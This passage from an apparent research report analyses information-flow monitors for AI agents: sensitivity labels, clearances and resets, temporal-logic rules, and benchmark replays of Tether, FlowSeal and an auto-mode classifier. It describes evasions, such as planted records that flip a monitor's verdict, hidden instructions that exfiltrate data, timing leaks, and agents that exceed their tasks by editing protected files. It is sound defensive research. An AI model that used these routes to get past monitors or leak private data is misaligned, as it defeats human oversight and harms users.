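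Kekatos and colleagues wrote the logs for this test themselves because none of the three agent benchmarks they examined records real timestamps. The test shows that a program can check such a rule, but not how well the rule would work in practice.

Dogwood's operators also come from metric first-order temporal logic, according to InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers. Dogwood's "formerly within" operator is "once" with a time limit. In AWS's hosted service, that limit can't exceed 24 hours, so a ban that depends on an earlier read expires after a day at most, even if the designer wanted it to last longer.

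### Per-source clearing needs a set, and a version

Per-source clearing needs more memory because the monitor must handle any later clearance correctly. Suppose two runs leave different sets of uncleared sources, and only the first set contains the salary list. If a reviewer then clears every source in the second set in both runs, the salary list is still uncleared in the first run, so the monitor must block a send there and allow it in the second. It can do this only if its memory differed between the two runs before the clearance. With n possible sources there are 2ⁿ such sets, so the monitor needs at least n bits, one for each source.

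The monitor must also receive the names of the sources. Ferrando proves that if two histories look the same to a monitor but require different answers, no monitor with only that view can always be right. A logging system that removes file names for privacy would therefore make per-source clearing impossible, unless it replaced each name with a consistent code.

A file name isn't enough by itself, however. Suppose that after the reviewer clears the handbook at step 20, a colleague pastes a table of salaries into it, and the agent opens it again at step 22. The labeler marks it as sensitive, this time correctly. But "once cleared(handbook)" is still true, so the monitor ignores the new label. The clearance has to name the version v that the reviewer saw:

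always (send → ¬ ∃d,v (once sread(d, v) ∧ ¬ once cleared(d, v)))

The version can be a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, so any edit to the file changes it. The edited handbook is then a new, uncleared source, while rereading the old version causes no block.

An approval to send needs the same precision. In Dongol's example, an agent asks its user to approve each reply, and the monitor then permits the next message, whatever its content. A hidden instruction can make the agent send private data under that approval, and the monitor then blocks the reply the user wanted. If the approval specifies the exact text, the monitor permits only that text to be sent.

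The record of clearances must also come from a source that outsiders can't write to. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that flagged bank transfers to any payee not found earlier in the account data. A single planted line, formatted like an account record, reversed the verdict in 94% of the 403 runs that the rule had flagged. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. The planted line then failed in every run, and the rule flagged as many attacks and harmless runs as before. An attacker who could forge the lookup or compromise the account system would still succeed. For a sensitivity label, the equivalent is to accept clearances only from the review system's own records, never from a written claim that a reviewer approved.

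### Files inherit labels

The formulas so far treat the context as the only place where sensitive data can go. An agent also writes files, and Tether, the monitor that Sistla and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, shows what a reset has to do about them. Tether keeps a taint T for the context and a label σ(r) for each file r. Leaving aside the labels of folders, its main rules are:

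| Action | Change |
|---|---|
| read r | T ← T ⊔ σ(r) |
| write to r | σ(r) ← σ(r) ⊔ T |
| create r | σ(r) ← T |
| copy r to d | σ(d) ← σ(r) |
| delete r | σ(r) ← lowest label |
| upload r | none; the policy checks T ⊔ σ(r) first |

Copying and deleting can lower a file's label, which is safe because the old contents are gone, but writing can't lower it because some of the old contents may remain.

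In the example from Sistla and colleagues, the agent copies the inventory `servers.csv`, labeled Sensitive, over the Public status report `report.txt`. The copy command puts nothing into the agent's context, so T stays Public while the report becomes Sensitive. Resetting the context would change nothing, and Tether would still refuse to upload the report.

Now suppose the agent reads the inventory and writes its findings into the report, but the label was false because the company had already published the inventory. Someone notices the error and resets the context.

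| Action | Context T | `report.txt` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| read `servers.csv` | Sensitive | Public | allowed |
| write to `report.txt` | Sensitive | Sensitive | allowed |
| reset the context only | Public | Sensitive | |
| upload `report.txt` | Public | Sensitive | denied |
| read `report.txt` | Sensitive | Sensitive | allowed |

The upload fails because the report has its own label. If the agent then opens the report to find out why, this taints the context again and undoes the reset.

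Correcting the label on `servers.csv` doesn't clear the report's label either. Tether stores the result of each join but not the sources behind it, so nothing links the report's label to the one on `servers.csv`. One solution is to make each label a set of sources and versions. The report's label would be {`servers.csv` version 1}, and joining two labels would take their union. The monitor would look up which sources are still sensitive only when the agent tries to send something, so clearing a source once would apply to the context, the report and every copy. Tether's rules work with any suitably ordered collection of labels, including these sets. But its policies compare labels with fixed values, so the list of cleared sources would have to become part of the monitor's state.

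Resetting only the context can also let sensitive data through. Because a new file takes the context's current taint, a file the agent writes from memory after the reset starts as Public. This is harmless if the inventory is already public, but if the label was correct, the file may contain the secret. Clearing the context's contents along with its label prevents this.

Rules over a log of past events have more trouble with derived files. Sistla and colleagues wrote a Dogwood version of their example, which forbids uploading a file if the agent copied the inventory into it and has not rewritten it since:

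upload(x) is forbidden if ¬write(x) since copy(`servers.csv`, x)

Rewriting the file acts as the reset. But if the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file to the report, this rule no longer matches, and the policy needs another rule for two copies. With m kinds of copying action and chains of up to k copies, there are m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns, so three kinds of action and up to four copies give 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120. AWS allows at most three temporal operators in a policy, and each copy takes one, so its hosted service can't express the rule for four copies in this form. A broader rule could forbid uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block uploading a copy of a public template. Tether needs only one upload rule because each copying action passes the label to the new file.

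### What a reset does to Tether's proofs

Tether has no action for declassification. Adding one would take only a short rule, but some of Sistla and colleagues' proofs would have to change. They proved seven guarantees for the 24-rule policy they tested, which blocked 4.7% of harmless runs. Each proof covers runs of any length by induction, showing that the guarantee holds at the start and that no allowed action can break it, so a declassification action would add a case to every proof. Redoing the proofs may take little work, since language models drafted them and the proof system Lean checked them, but deciding what the new policy should guarantee is harder.

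The guarantees against reading secrets and against exfiltration would need an exception, because they refer to the labels that files had at the start. For example, the exfiltration guarantee is that data that starts as Secret never reaches an outside host. If someone lowers the data's label during the run and the agent then uploads it to an outside host, the guarantee is broken even if the release was right. The guarantee could be changed so that data that starts as Secret stays inside unless an authorized person has cleared that version of the data.

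Two other guarantees forbid an agent that has seen sensitive or untrusted data to gain administrator rights or edit protected system files. Their proofs depend on the context's taint never falling, so neither would hold if an action could reset the context. An action that lowers only file labels would not affect the guarantee about administrator rights. But the guarantee about protected files and a separate one about the integrity of system files both state that the labels of most of those files don't change. Both would need rewording if a reviewer could relabel such files. The remaining two guarantees, about lists of blocked and permitted hosts, would still hold because they don't depend on labels.

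### What a single run can't show

Even with correct rules and proofs, a monitor that watches one run can't check noninterference, which compares runs with different secrets. For example, the water utility's agent could have two versions, one that always uses the same layout and one that adds a blank page to the report if the salary bill exceeds a million dollars. In a year when the bill is lower, both produce the same log. The second version still leaks, because anyone who knows how it works can infer from the missing page that the bill doesn't exceed a million. A monitor that sees only the log has to give both versions the same verdict.

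A monitor can enforce the rule that nothing leaves without a recorded clearance, since the log of one run is enough to show a violation. Whether a cleared message gives away more than the reviewer intended also depends on other runs that might have happened. Computer scientists call this second kind of property a *hyperproperty*, because it concerns sets of runs.

Dongol gives an example in which every run obeys such a rule but information still leaks. The user approves the exact text of one reply. Before the agent sends it, a hidden instruction makes the model try to send a private value. If that value differs from the approved reply, the monitor blocks the attempt and the reply goes out at its planned time. If they are identical, the monitor allows the attempt and the same text goes out one step earlier. The recipient gets one approved message either way, but someone who can measure the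 timing learns whether the private value equals the reply. Sending approved messages only at fixed times would remove this signal.

Some logics can state the missing comparison directly. Epistemic temporal logic adds an operator for what an observer knows. *Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security* (2012) uses this operator to define noninterference with declassification. Under that definition, what the observer has seen must not rule out any secret that agrees with the released information. This is close to delimited release, but stated in terms of the observer's knowledge.

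A release can also depend on an event. *Dependency-Based Information Flow Analysis with Declassification in a Program Logic* (2015) describes each release with a formula for when it applies and a term for what it reveals. For the handbook, the formula would be "a reviewer has cleared version 1" and the term would be the text of version 1. Two states then have to agree on that text only if the formula is true in both.

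*VERONICA* (2020), a method for proving that programs with several concurrent parts are secure, requires that an observer's knowledge grow only when a declassification happens, a condition that fits resets well. It doesn't limit how much the observer learns at that point. In the paper's example, a program may reveal someone's day or month of birth. A check that the released value is one of the two would pass a program that chooses between them based on the year, which leaks information about the year. The condition can also reject a program that declassifies something wrongly but never publishes it. For a monitor, this would mean treating a mistaken clearance as an error as soon as it happens, before any data has left.

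### Running the program twice

Secure multi-execution avoids the limits of watching a single run by running the program twice. One copy receives all the data, while the other receives only public data and is the only one allowed to send anything outside. The public output can't depend on secrets, whatever the program does, because the copy that produces it never received them.

*Stateful Declassification Policies for Event-Driven Programs* (Vanhoef, De Groef and colleagues, 2014) extended this method to releases that depend on earlier events. It deals with scripts in web browsers, which often need private information such as the user's location but shouldn't pass it on. Each policy has two parts. The first specifies what to reveal about each event by itself, such as a rounded location. The second records past events and determines when to release information based on them. For example, it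 can add up the positions of mouse clicks and release the average after every hundred.

Another of their policies releases the rounded location each time the browser reports a new position, but only after the user has clicked a consent button. Like the global reset, this policy needs only one stored bit, but the click permits the release of positions that arrive later, while a global reset frees everything the agent has already read. The consent never expires, although the policy could add a time limit.

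Their definition of security compares two runs. Let D\*(I) be everything that policy D reveals about a sequence of events I. A program is secure under D if

D\*(I) = D\*(I′) ⟹ the public outputs are the same

Vanhoef and colleagues prove that any program satisfies this condition when run under their method, even one written to cheat. Programmers mark where a script uses released information, but security doesn't depend on the marks. A missing or deliberately false mark can only make the script behave incorrectly.

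The public copy of the water utility's agent would write the report without the handbook, so a false label would leave the newspaper with a plainly formatted report instead of none. When a reviewer cleared the handbook, the policy would pass that version to the public copy, which could then format the report properly. The salary list would stay with the private copy throughout.

The policies in this approach are small programs, and Vanhoef and colleagues concede that this makes it harder to see what they release and easier to get them wrong. The two copies would also need separate storage, since a file saved by the private copy and opened by the public one would carry secrets across. Each additional sensitivity level requires another copy, which takes little computation for a browser script but a lot for a long agent run. The proofs also assume that a program always gives the same output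 for the same input. A language model usually doesn't, so the two copies of an agent could write different reports even when no secret was involved.

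## Replayed agent runs: how often false labels block work, and what a reset changes

The value of a reset depends on how often a monitor blocks harmless work and how many of those blocks come from a false label. Researchers can estimate this by replaying recorded runs step by step through a monitor and counting the runs it would have stopped. Two groups did so in 2026, one with Tether's spreading labels and one with rules in temporal logic. Neither measured how often a labeler marks a harmless read as sensitive, so the effect of the remedies has to be calculated.

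### Tether on two coding benchmarks

Sistla and colleagues replayed runs of an agent doing ordinary software work on Linux machines. The runs came from MonitoringBenchHonest, a benchmark of 88 system-administration tasks, and LinuxArena, a benchmark of more than 340 software-engineering tasks. The agent did only its assigned task in the harmless runs and also pursued a harmful side task in the attack runs. Tether executed each recorded command in a sandbox and checked its effects against the 24-rule policy.

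| Benchmark | Attack runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Both | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |

Of the 74 false blocks, 57 had nothing to do with sensitive data. In 50 runs the agent edited a protected system file, such as the list of user accounts, although its task didn't call for it. In seven it contacted an outside host that the task hadn't declared. Sistla and colleagues think Tether was right to block these runs, and suggest that it could prompt the user instead. The other 17 runs, 1.1% of all harmless runs, contained commands such as a recursive search of the whole disk, which Tether treats as reading every file on it. So even a perfect way of clearing labels would have reduced the blocked runs from 74 to 57, or from 4.7% to 3.6% of harmless runs.

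Sistla and colleagues call the problem with searches a fundamental limitation of watching system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. These calls show that a search program read a secret file and later printed something, but not what it did with the data in between, because that happened in the program's own memory without any calls. A search that found its word only in public files can therefore make the same sequence of calls as one that found it in a secret file. Comparing the printed text with the secret file would catch a copied line, but not a count of matching lines.

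Relabeling in its usual form wouldn't have helped with these 17 runs. The labels on the secret files were correct, so a stronger model that judged only whether the files were sensitive should have upheld them. A reviewer or model would have to see the search's output to tell whether anything from the files reached the agent. In some of these runs there may have been no taint to clear. Tether's policy lets the agent read files labeled Sensitive, which raises the taint, but it blocks any command that reads a file labeled Secret, and a blocked command changes no labels. After such a block, the agent needs a narrower search rather than a reset. A recorded agent can't try one. The 4.7% is therefore the share of runs with at least one block, and some of those tasks might have succeeded anyway.

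On the same runs, Sistla and colleagues tested auto mode, a monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code that relies on a language model's judgment. It blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs and missed 8.4% of the attacks. With Tether's policy added to its instructions, it blocked 3.5% and missed 10.8%.

### Runs outside the count

Tether's perfect detection holds only for runs that it can follow completely. Sistla and colleagues left out runs that they couldn't replay to the end, runs whose outside services they couldn't imitate, and runs with background processes, database queries or other actions that Tether doesn't model. *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench*, by Kucukkurt and Elasky, describes the full test set, MonitoringBenchHonest, which has 550 attack runs and 550 harmless ones. After the exclusions, Tether's results cover 36% of the attacks and 40% of the harmless runs. If Tether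 missed every excluded attack, it would detect only 36% of the attacks in the full set.

Sistla and colleagues estimate that a stricter policy, forbidding background processes and databases altogether, would intercept another 36.3% of the MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 71.5% of the LinuxArena runs. But it would also stop harmless work that needs a database, and the 4.7% doesn't include those blocks. No rule about data flow could catch a further 28.2% and 22.1% of runs, respectively, because judging them requires reading the content. For example, an agent might put malicious code into a file it has permission to edit.

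Kucukkurt and Elasky tested six language models as monitors on all 1,100 runs. The most accurate, Kimi K3, caught 85.8% of the attacks and flagged 2.4% of the harmless runs. This isn't directly comparable with Tether's result, because the runs that Tether can't follow may be harder or easier for a model than the rest.

Even for the runs in scope, detecting all 344 attacks does not rule out a small miss rate. If the runs were independent, a monitor that misses 0.9% of attacks would still have about a one in twenty chance of detecting all 344.

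Tether's 4.7% false-block rate is also closer to what a monitor can achieve after careful tuning than to what an organization would see on its first day. Sistla and colleagues used a language model to help refine the policy, testing it on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too many harmless ones. They also set each task's labels and permitted hosts from its description, and allowed writes to a restricted folder if the task required them. Someone doing this for the water utility would probably have noticed that the secretary's handbook was marked sensitive and corrected the label before the run.

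### Rules that wait for an approval

Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs through the temporal-logic monitor MonPoly. They wrote five general rules, each forbidding one kind of action unless an approval came earlier: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating a device. In AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o without any defense, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, 95% interval 22.0% to 37.8%). They also flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, a benchmark whose attacks are chains of harmless-looking calls that end in a harmful one. STAC has no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure false blocks.

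Unlike the false block on the water report, these blocks come from rules based on the type of tool, not from a labeler's judgment of the data. Under such a rule, the monitor would block every email the utility's agent tried to send until someone approved it, whatever the agent had read. In AgentDojo, each run's only user message comes at the start, so the user can't approve anything the agent proposes later. STAC's tool calls include an approval in only six of the 483 chains, and neither benchmark records real timestamps. Researchers therefore can't use these recordings to test human review or a time limit measured by the clock. The recordings do preserve the order of calls, so researchers could test a window counted in steps.

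Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a set of airline and retail tasks in which the agent must get the user's confirmation before it changes anything. In 52.5% of the runs, the user gave explicit permission before a change. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so the runs can't be used to measure how often an approval releases something harmful.

Without approvals, the rules can't distinguish an attack from a legitimate task that uses the same tools. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because those tasks are meant to move money. On the travel tasks, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules this general are suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking.

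False blocks fell when the rules used more of a run's history. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the money rule with one that flags only transfers to unknown payees, which reduced flags on harmless banking runs from 11 of 25 to 6. Detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for email recipients reduced flags on harmless office runs from 7 of 46 to 5, and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. These samples are small, but across all the models in AgentDojo's recordings, the payee rule removed the flag from 75 of 700 harmless banking runs and added none. A known payee works like a clearance, because an earlier event allows a transfer that the monitor would otherwise block. Any monitor that relies on provenance this way has to protect the provenance fields from tampering.

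Kekatos and colleagues found that their own software was granting false clearances. It counted a call as an approval if the tool's name contained any word on a list, and the list included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also appears in "slack". As a result, 595 calls that added or removed users of the messaging service Slack counted as approvals, and each one switched off the rules for the rest of its run. After the correction, detection on the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%. The labeler at the water utility made the same kind of error when it found "secret" in "secretary" and blocked a harmless email. The user notices a blocked email, but a false clearance can go unnoticed until someone checks the log.

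### One percent of reads, forty percent of runs

Suppose a labeler wrongly marks 1% of harmless reads as sensitive, and an agent makes 50 reads, all of them harmless. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that a mistake on one read makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. With a sticky label, one mistake is enough to block the email at the end. The chance of at least one is

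1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.395

so 39.5% of the runs get stuck. For runs of 200 reads the figure is 86.6%. To keep it at 5% for runs of 50 reads, the labeler could make a mistake on only about one harmless read in a thousand.

With a time window of ten reads, only the last ten labels count, and the chance that the monitor is blocking at any given moment is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096

or 9.6%. The window doesn't prevent any false labels. An agent that reports to someone outside after every read would still run into a block in 39.5% of its runs, but each block would lift after ten further reads unless another false label had followed.

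The window also drops true labels. Suppose one of the 50 reads is truly sensitive, each is equally likely to be the one, and the labeler flags 95% of sensitive reads. When the agent sends its email after the last read, the sensitive read is still inside the window in only one run in five, so the chance that its label blocks the email falls from 95% to 19%. A monitor that kept labels sticky but ignored four out of five at random would do equally well, leaving 9.5% of harmless runs stuck and detecting the same 19% of sensitive ones. The window is better than this random choice only if old reads are less likely than recent ones to end up in the message. That may be true of an agent that handles a series of unrelated requests, but it is unlikely for one that collects material for a report and writes it at the end.

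### The price of a second labeler

Now suppose that a second labeler checks every label and upholds only 5% of the false ones. False labels then survive on 1% × 5% = 0.05% of harmless reads, and the share of stuck runs is

1 − 0.9995⁵⁰ = 0.025

or 2.5%. Its own mistakes are the price. If it also clears 5% of the true labels, detection falls from 95% to 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.3%. This looks like a modest loss, but it almost doubles the share of sensitive reads that escape the monitor, from 5% to nearly 10%.

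Asking again makes things worse. If the second labeler judges each request afresh, the chance that at least one of ten requests clears the same true label is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.401

or 40%. A designer might still be tempted to allow a second request, because it would cut the stuck runs further, from 2.5% to about 0.1%. But it would also raise the chance of clearing a true label from 5% to almost 10%. Each item therefore needs one binding ruling, where an item is a particular version of a particular file, and the monitor should answer every later request by looking up that ruling.

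| Treatment of labels | Harmless runs blocked at the final email | Sensitive reads whose label still counts then |
|---|---|---|
| sticky | 39.5% | 95% |
| ten-read window | 9.6% | 19% |
| second labeler, one ruling per label | 2.5% | 90.3% |
| second labeler, ten requests per label | almost none | 57% |

The same formulas apply to a human reviewer, with her error rates in place of the model's.

### When secrets are rare

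How far anyone should trust a label, or a clearance, also depends on how often agents read sensitive data. Suppose 0.5% of reads are truly sensitive. In 8,000 runs of 50 reads each, the labelers from the previous calculation would produce these numbers:

| | Truly sensitive | Harmless | Share truly sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| all reads | 2,000 | 398,000 | 0.5% |
| labeled sensitive | 1,900 | 3,980 | 32.3% |
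| label cleared by the second labeler | 95 | 3,781 | 2.5% |
| label upheld by the second labeler | 1,805 | 199 | 90.1% |

Only about a third of the labels are true, even though the labeler classifies 99% of harmless reads correctly. About 1 in 41 of the labels that the second labeler clears is true. If each false label blocks one task and each wrong clearance causes one leak, clearing is worthwhile only if a leak is less than 3,781 / 95, or about 40, times as bad as a blocked task. If a leak is 99 times as bad, the second labeler would have to clear no more than about 2% of true labels, instead of the current 5%, for clearing to be worthwhile.

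Labels are mostly false here because harmless reads outnumber sensitive ones by 199 to 1, so a small error rate on the harmless reads produces more labels than a high success rate on the sensitive ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect, and overlooking it the base-rate fallacy. If π is the share of reads that are sensitive, d the share of those that the labeler recognizes, and f the share of harmless reads that it mislabels, then

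share of labels that are true = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies this formula to programs that watch computers for break-ins. It starts with a medical example. If a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then imagines a small office network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, it can flag no more than about one harmless record in 100,000 if at least two-thirds of its alarms are to be real. If it flags one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real.

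Axelsson concluded that a detector's false alarm rate limits its usefulness more than its ability to recognize intrusions does. The same is true of the labeler. If it recognized every sensitive read instead of 95%, the share of true labels would rise only from 32.3% to 33.4%. Halving its mistakes on harmless reads would raise the share to 48.8%.

The imbalance can be much greater in practice. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers (2026)* cites measurements from one large security operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. Attacks were unusually common in Tether's replay, so 344 of its 418 blocks (82%) stopped one. If one run in a thousand were an attack and the false-block rate stayed at 4.7%, only about 2% of its blocks would stop an attack.

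When sensitive reads are rarer, a larger share of "saw sensitive data" labels are false, but a smaller share of clearances are mistaken. The next table varies only the share of sensitive reads and keeps both labelers' error rates fixed.

| Reads that are sensitive | Labels that are true | Cleared labels that were true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4.5% | 1 in 401 |
| 0.5% | 32.3% | 1 in 41 |
| 5% | 83.3% | 1 in 5 |

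A second labeler that works well for an agent in the press office could therefore be dangerous in the payroll office, even though it is equally accurate in both. Before moving a labeler to a new kind of work, an organization needs to estimate how much of the data involved is sensitive.

The base rate also affects the people who review labels. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, but studies of power station and factory operators suggested to him that most would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. If 0.5% of reads are sensitive, two-thirds of the labels sent to a reviewer would be false.

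### When errors cluster

All these figures assume independent errors, but real errors tend to cluster. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured this clustering for a detector that reads a model's internal activity and flags calls in which an agent is about to reveal a secret. In runs where the agent never revealed the secret, the detector scored a median of 23 calls. At a nominal rate of 5% false flags per call, independent errors would produce at least one flag in 69% of these runs. Because the flags clustered in the same runs, the actual figure was 59%, roughly what 17 independent calls would produce.

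Clustering lowers the share of stuck runs in the same way. In the extreme case, where the labeler mislabels either every read in a run or none, a 1% error rate leaves 1% of runs stuck instead of 39.5%. But the errors may fall on the same jobs each time. If every public report at the water utility requires reading the secretary's mislabeled handbook, the agent that writes those reports gets stuck every time while other agents work normally. One lasting correction to the handbook's label would free all of those runs.

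A time window does worse with this kind of error. An agent that reopens the handbook every few steps restarts the window each time, so the block never lifts. The 9.6% figure is too low for such a run.

The second labeler's usefulness depends on how it performs on the first labeler's mistakes. If it misjudges 5% of harmless files in general but half of those that misled the first labeler, because the same features mislead both, the share of stuck runs would be 22.2% rather than 2.5%. For detection, shared errors do less harm than separate ones. If the second labeler misjudges 5% of all sensitive files, and these are exactly the files the first one missed, it never reviews them and detection stays at 95%. If the two labelers miss entirely different files, detection falls to 90%.

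Raghav also tried adding a second check that read the same input as the detector. The run stopped only if both flagged the same call, much as relabeling keeps a block only if both labelers agree. When at most 5% of the runs where the agent kept the secret could be stopped, the detector alone caught 10 of 38 leaking runs, and the best pair caught 9. A second labeler is therefore more likely to help if it has information the first lacked, such as the text of a file that the first judged by its name.

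The 40% chance of a wrong clearance after ten requests also applies only if the judgments are independent. A labeler that always gives the same answer about the same file would have only a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, however often the agent asked. If the agent rewords its request each time, the answers may vary more, which would move the risk toward 40%. A binding ruling keeps the risk at 5% whether or not the agent rewords its requests.

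But a binding ruling also makes wrong clearances permanent, and these may have something in common. The second labeler could average 1 wrong clearance in 41 by clearing every salary list in some unusual format and judging everything else correctly. A reviewer should therefore check a random sample of cleared labels. If 1 in 41 is wrong, a sample of 100 has about a 92% chance of containing at least one wrong clearance. After finding one, the reviewer can look for similar files.

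## Model experiments: relabeling with a second or stronger model

The calculations above assumed a second labeler that upholds 5% of false labels and clears 5% of true ones. In the closest experiments, a second model judges an outgoing message or a proposed action, so the results apply only indirectly to labels. The experiments also differ in what the second model sees, when it runs and whether it can clear anything.

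### Three design choices

Suppose the monitor is about to block the water report because the agent has read `secretary-handbook.txt`. The designer could show the second model any of the following:

| The second model sees | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| the labeled file | Is this file sensitive? | it can't tell whether the message contains anything from the file |
| the file and the outgoing message | Does the message reveal the file's contents? | it takes the label as given |
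| the user's requests and the agent's tool calls | Did the user ask for this action? | it doesn't see the data |
| the whole conversation | all three | text from the agent or from outsiders can mislead it |

A model can correct the label only if it evaluates the file itself. The result can then apply to every later run that reads the same version of the file. If the model evaluates a message or an action instead, the label stays in place and the result applies only to that message or action.

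The second model can run as soon as the labeler marks a read as sensitive, or only when the monitor is about to block something. An early check stops a false label before it spreads to the agent's files, while a late check can use the actual message and isn't needed in runs that never send anything. But waiting saves little if every run ends with an email. In the earlier example of 8,000 runs, the first labeler marked 5,880 reads as sensitive. If errors are independent, about 4,200 of those runs contain at least one label, so a late check would still run about 4,200 times, sometimes on several files at once.

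The designer also has to decide what happens when the two labelers disagree. If the second model may clear labels, its label ℓ₂ replaces the first label ℓ₁. If it may only uphold or raise them, the monitor uses ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, which is never lower than ℓ₁. Under this second rule, false blocks become more common if the second model checks every read. If each labeler independently mislabels 1% of harmless reads, the share of stuck runs rises from 39.5% with one labeler to 63.4% with two. A second model that can't clear labels can help with a false one only by referring it to someone who can.

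### FlowSeal: comparing the message with the protected records

FlowSeal, which Shim and colleagues published in September 2026, can use a second language model to check data before an agent releases it. Before the run, the data's owner or an automated process registers each sensitive record with its text, its owner and the people who may receive it. A program outside the agent then intercepts every outgoing call. It lets messages to trusted recipients through and blocks messages to blacklisted ones. For an unknown recipient, it calls the second model, which has no access to the agent's conversation.

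This checker receives the exact text of the message and the protected records that the recipient isn't cleared to see. It is instructed to block anything that reveals, confirms, denies, paraphrases or summarizes a record. It answers only SAFE or BLOCKED, because an explanation could give away what the records contain.

Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal in simulated office applications, using 105 scenarios in which an outsider tries to extract private data from the agent. They also wrote a harmless version of each, in which someone asks for help that requires no private data, and ran every scenario three times. To find out what the checker contributes, they replaced it with two fixed answers:

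| Messages to unknown recipients | Private items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| always block | 1.3% | 0% |
| always allow | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| model checker decides | 0.5% | 72.4% |

The checker prevented nearly all the leaks that "always allow" let through, but it lowered the task completion rate by seven percentage points. Whether it is worth using depends on how common leak attempts are. If a leak is 99 times as bad as a failed task, and we treat the leaked share as the chance of a leak, the checker is the better choice once about 0.3% of runs involve an attempt.

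The zero for "always block" partly reflects how the test was set up. Every recipient counted as unknown, and the simulated data owners ignored all requests for permission, so the agent could not answer anyone. An organization with a list of trusted recipients would get more work done under the same rule. The leakage figures, 1.3% for "always block" and 0.5% for FlowSeal, are also too close to rank, since blocking every message can hardly release more than blocking some of them. A language model did the scoring, and when Shim and colleagues used two other models as the judge, FlowSeal's figure rose to 1.0% with one and 0.8% with the other.

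The low leakage also depends on the agent's cooperation. FlowSeal gives the agent instructions that identify the protected records and explain how to ask for permission. Without these instructions, leakage rose to 8.8%, even though the interceptor and the checker were still running. The agent presumably tried to send private data more often, and the checker missed some of it. With the interceptor switched off, leakage was 28.4% despite the instructions.

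The full version of FlowSeal kept leakage at or below 3.3% against every kind of attempt that Shim and colleagues tried. In a smaller test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, it leaked nothing, while a defense called PrivacyChecker leaked 34.7% of the private items. PrivacyChecker also uses a language model, but that model reads the record of the agent's run, including text written by the outsider, and the agent can ignore its verdict. The comparison doesn't show how much each of these two differences contributed to the gap.

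### Errors that remain in FlowSeal

The checker's main failure is that it may not recognize a sensitive value when a message paraphrases it or embeds it in a longer sentence. It also blocks some harmless messages, such as those that mention a protected record by name without revealing its contents. Shim and colleagues suggest running a simple pattern matcher first to settle the straightforward cases, which would leave the paraphrases to the model. In a separate failure, the agent released a health detail that nobody had registered. The checker had nothing to compare it with, so it could have caught the detail only if registration had been more complete.

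In one recorded run, the agent rewrote a blocked text in vaguer terms and submitted it to the checker before posting, and the checker returned SAFE. When the agent then tried to post the text, the interceptor ran the same kind of check again, which returned BLOCKED. The inconsistency did no harm here because the second result was stricter. But FlowSeal lets the agent revise a message and try again after each block. A binding ruling on each file would stop repeated requests about a label, but it wouldn't stop these retries because every draft is new. The monitor would have to limit the number of drafts.

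FlowSeal also did worse when private data should have been released. Shim and colleagues rewrote the scenarios as legitimate requests and had the data's owner consent whenever the agent asked. The agent completed 32.7% of these disclosures under FlowSeal, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under four other defenses. Under FlowSeal it asked for consent an average of 0.71 times per run, compared with about once under the others. Shim and colleagues attribute the gap to the agent asking less often. A review process that starts only when the agent requests it would probably have the same problem. A monitor can avoid this by requesting the review itself whenever it blocks something.

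None of these tests included a false label. The protected records were private, and the harmless tasks didn't need them. The results therefore show how well a model can clear a message that was tainted only because the agent had opened a sensitive file, as when the water utility's agent has opened the real salary list but put nothing from it in the report. If someone had wrongly registered the handbook as a protected record and the report repeated a standard paragraph from it, the correct answer under the checker's instructions would still be BLOCKED. A monitor could handle both cases by first checking whether the message draws on the file and, if it does, having a model judge whether the file is sensitive.

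### Auto mode: a quick check and a careful one

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a two-stage check that is closer to relabeling in one respect, because its second stage reviews only what the first stage flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a classifier that judges the agent's actions before they run. Routine actions such as reading files or editing the current project skip it. For the rest, the first stage gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model gets the same input again and reasons before deciding.

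Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The last column, calculated from Anthropic's figures, shows the share of first-stage flags that the second stage removed.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages | Flags removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| real calls | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked | 95% |
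| overeager actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed | 11% |
| synthetic data exfiltration | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed | 4% |

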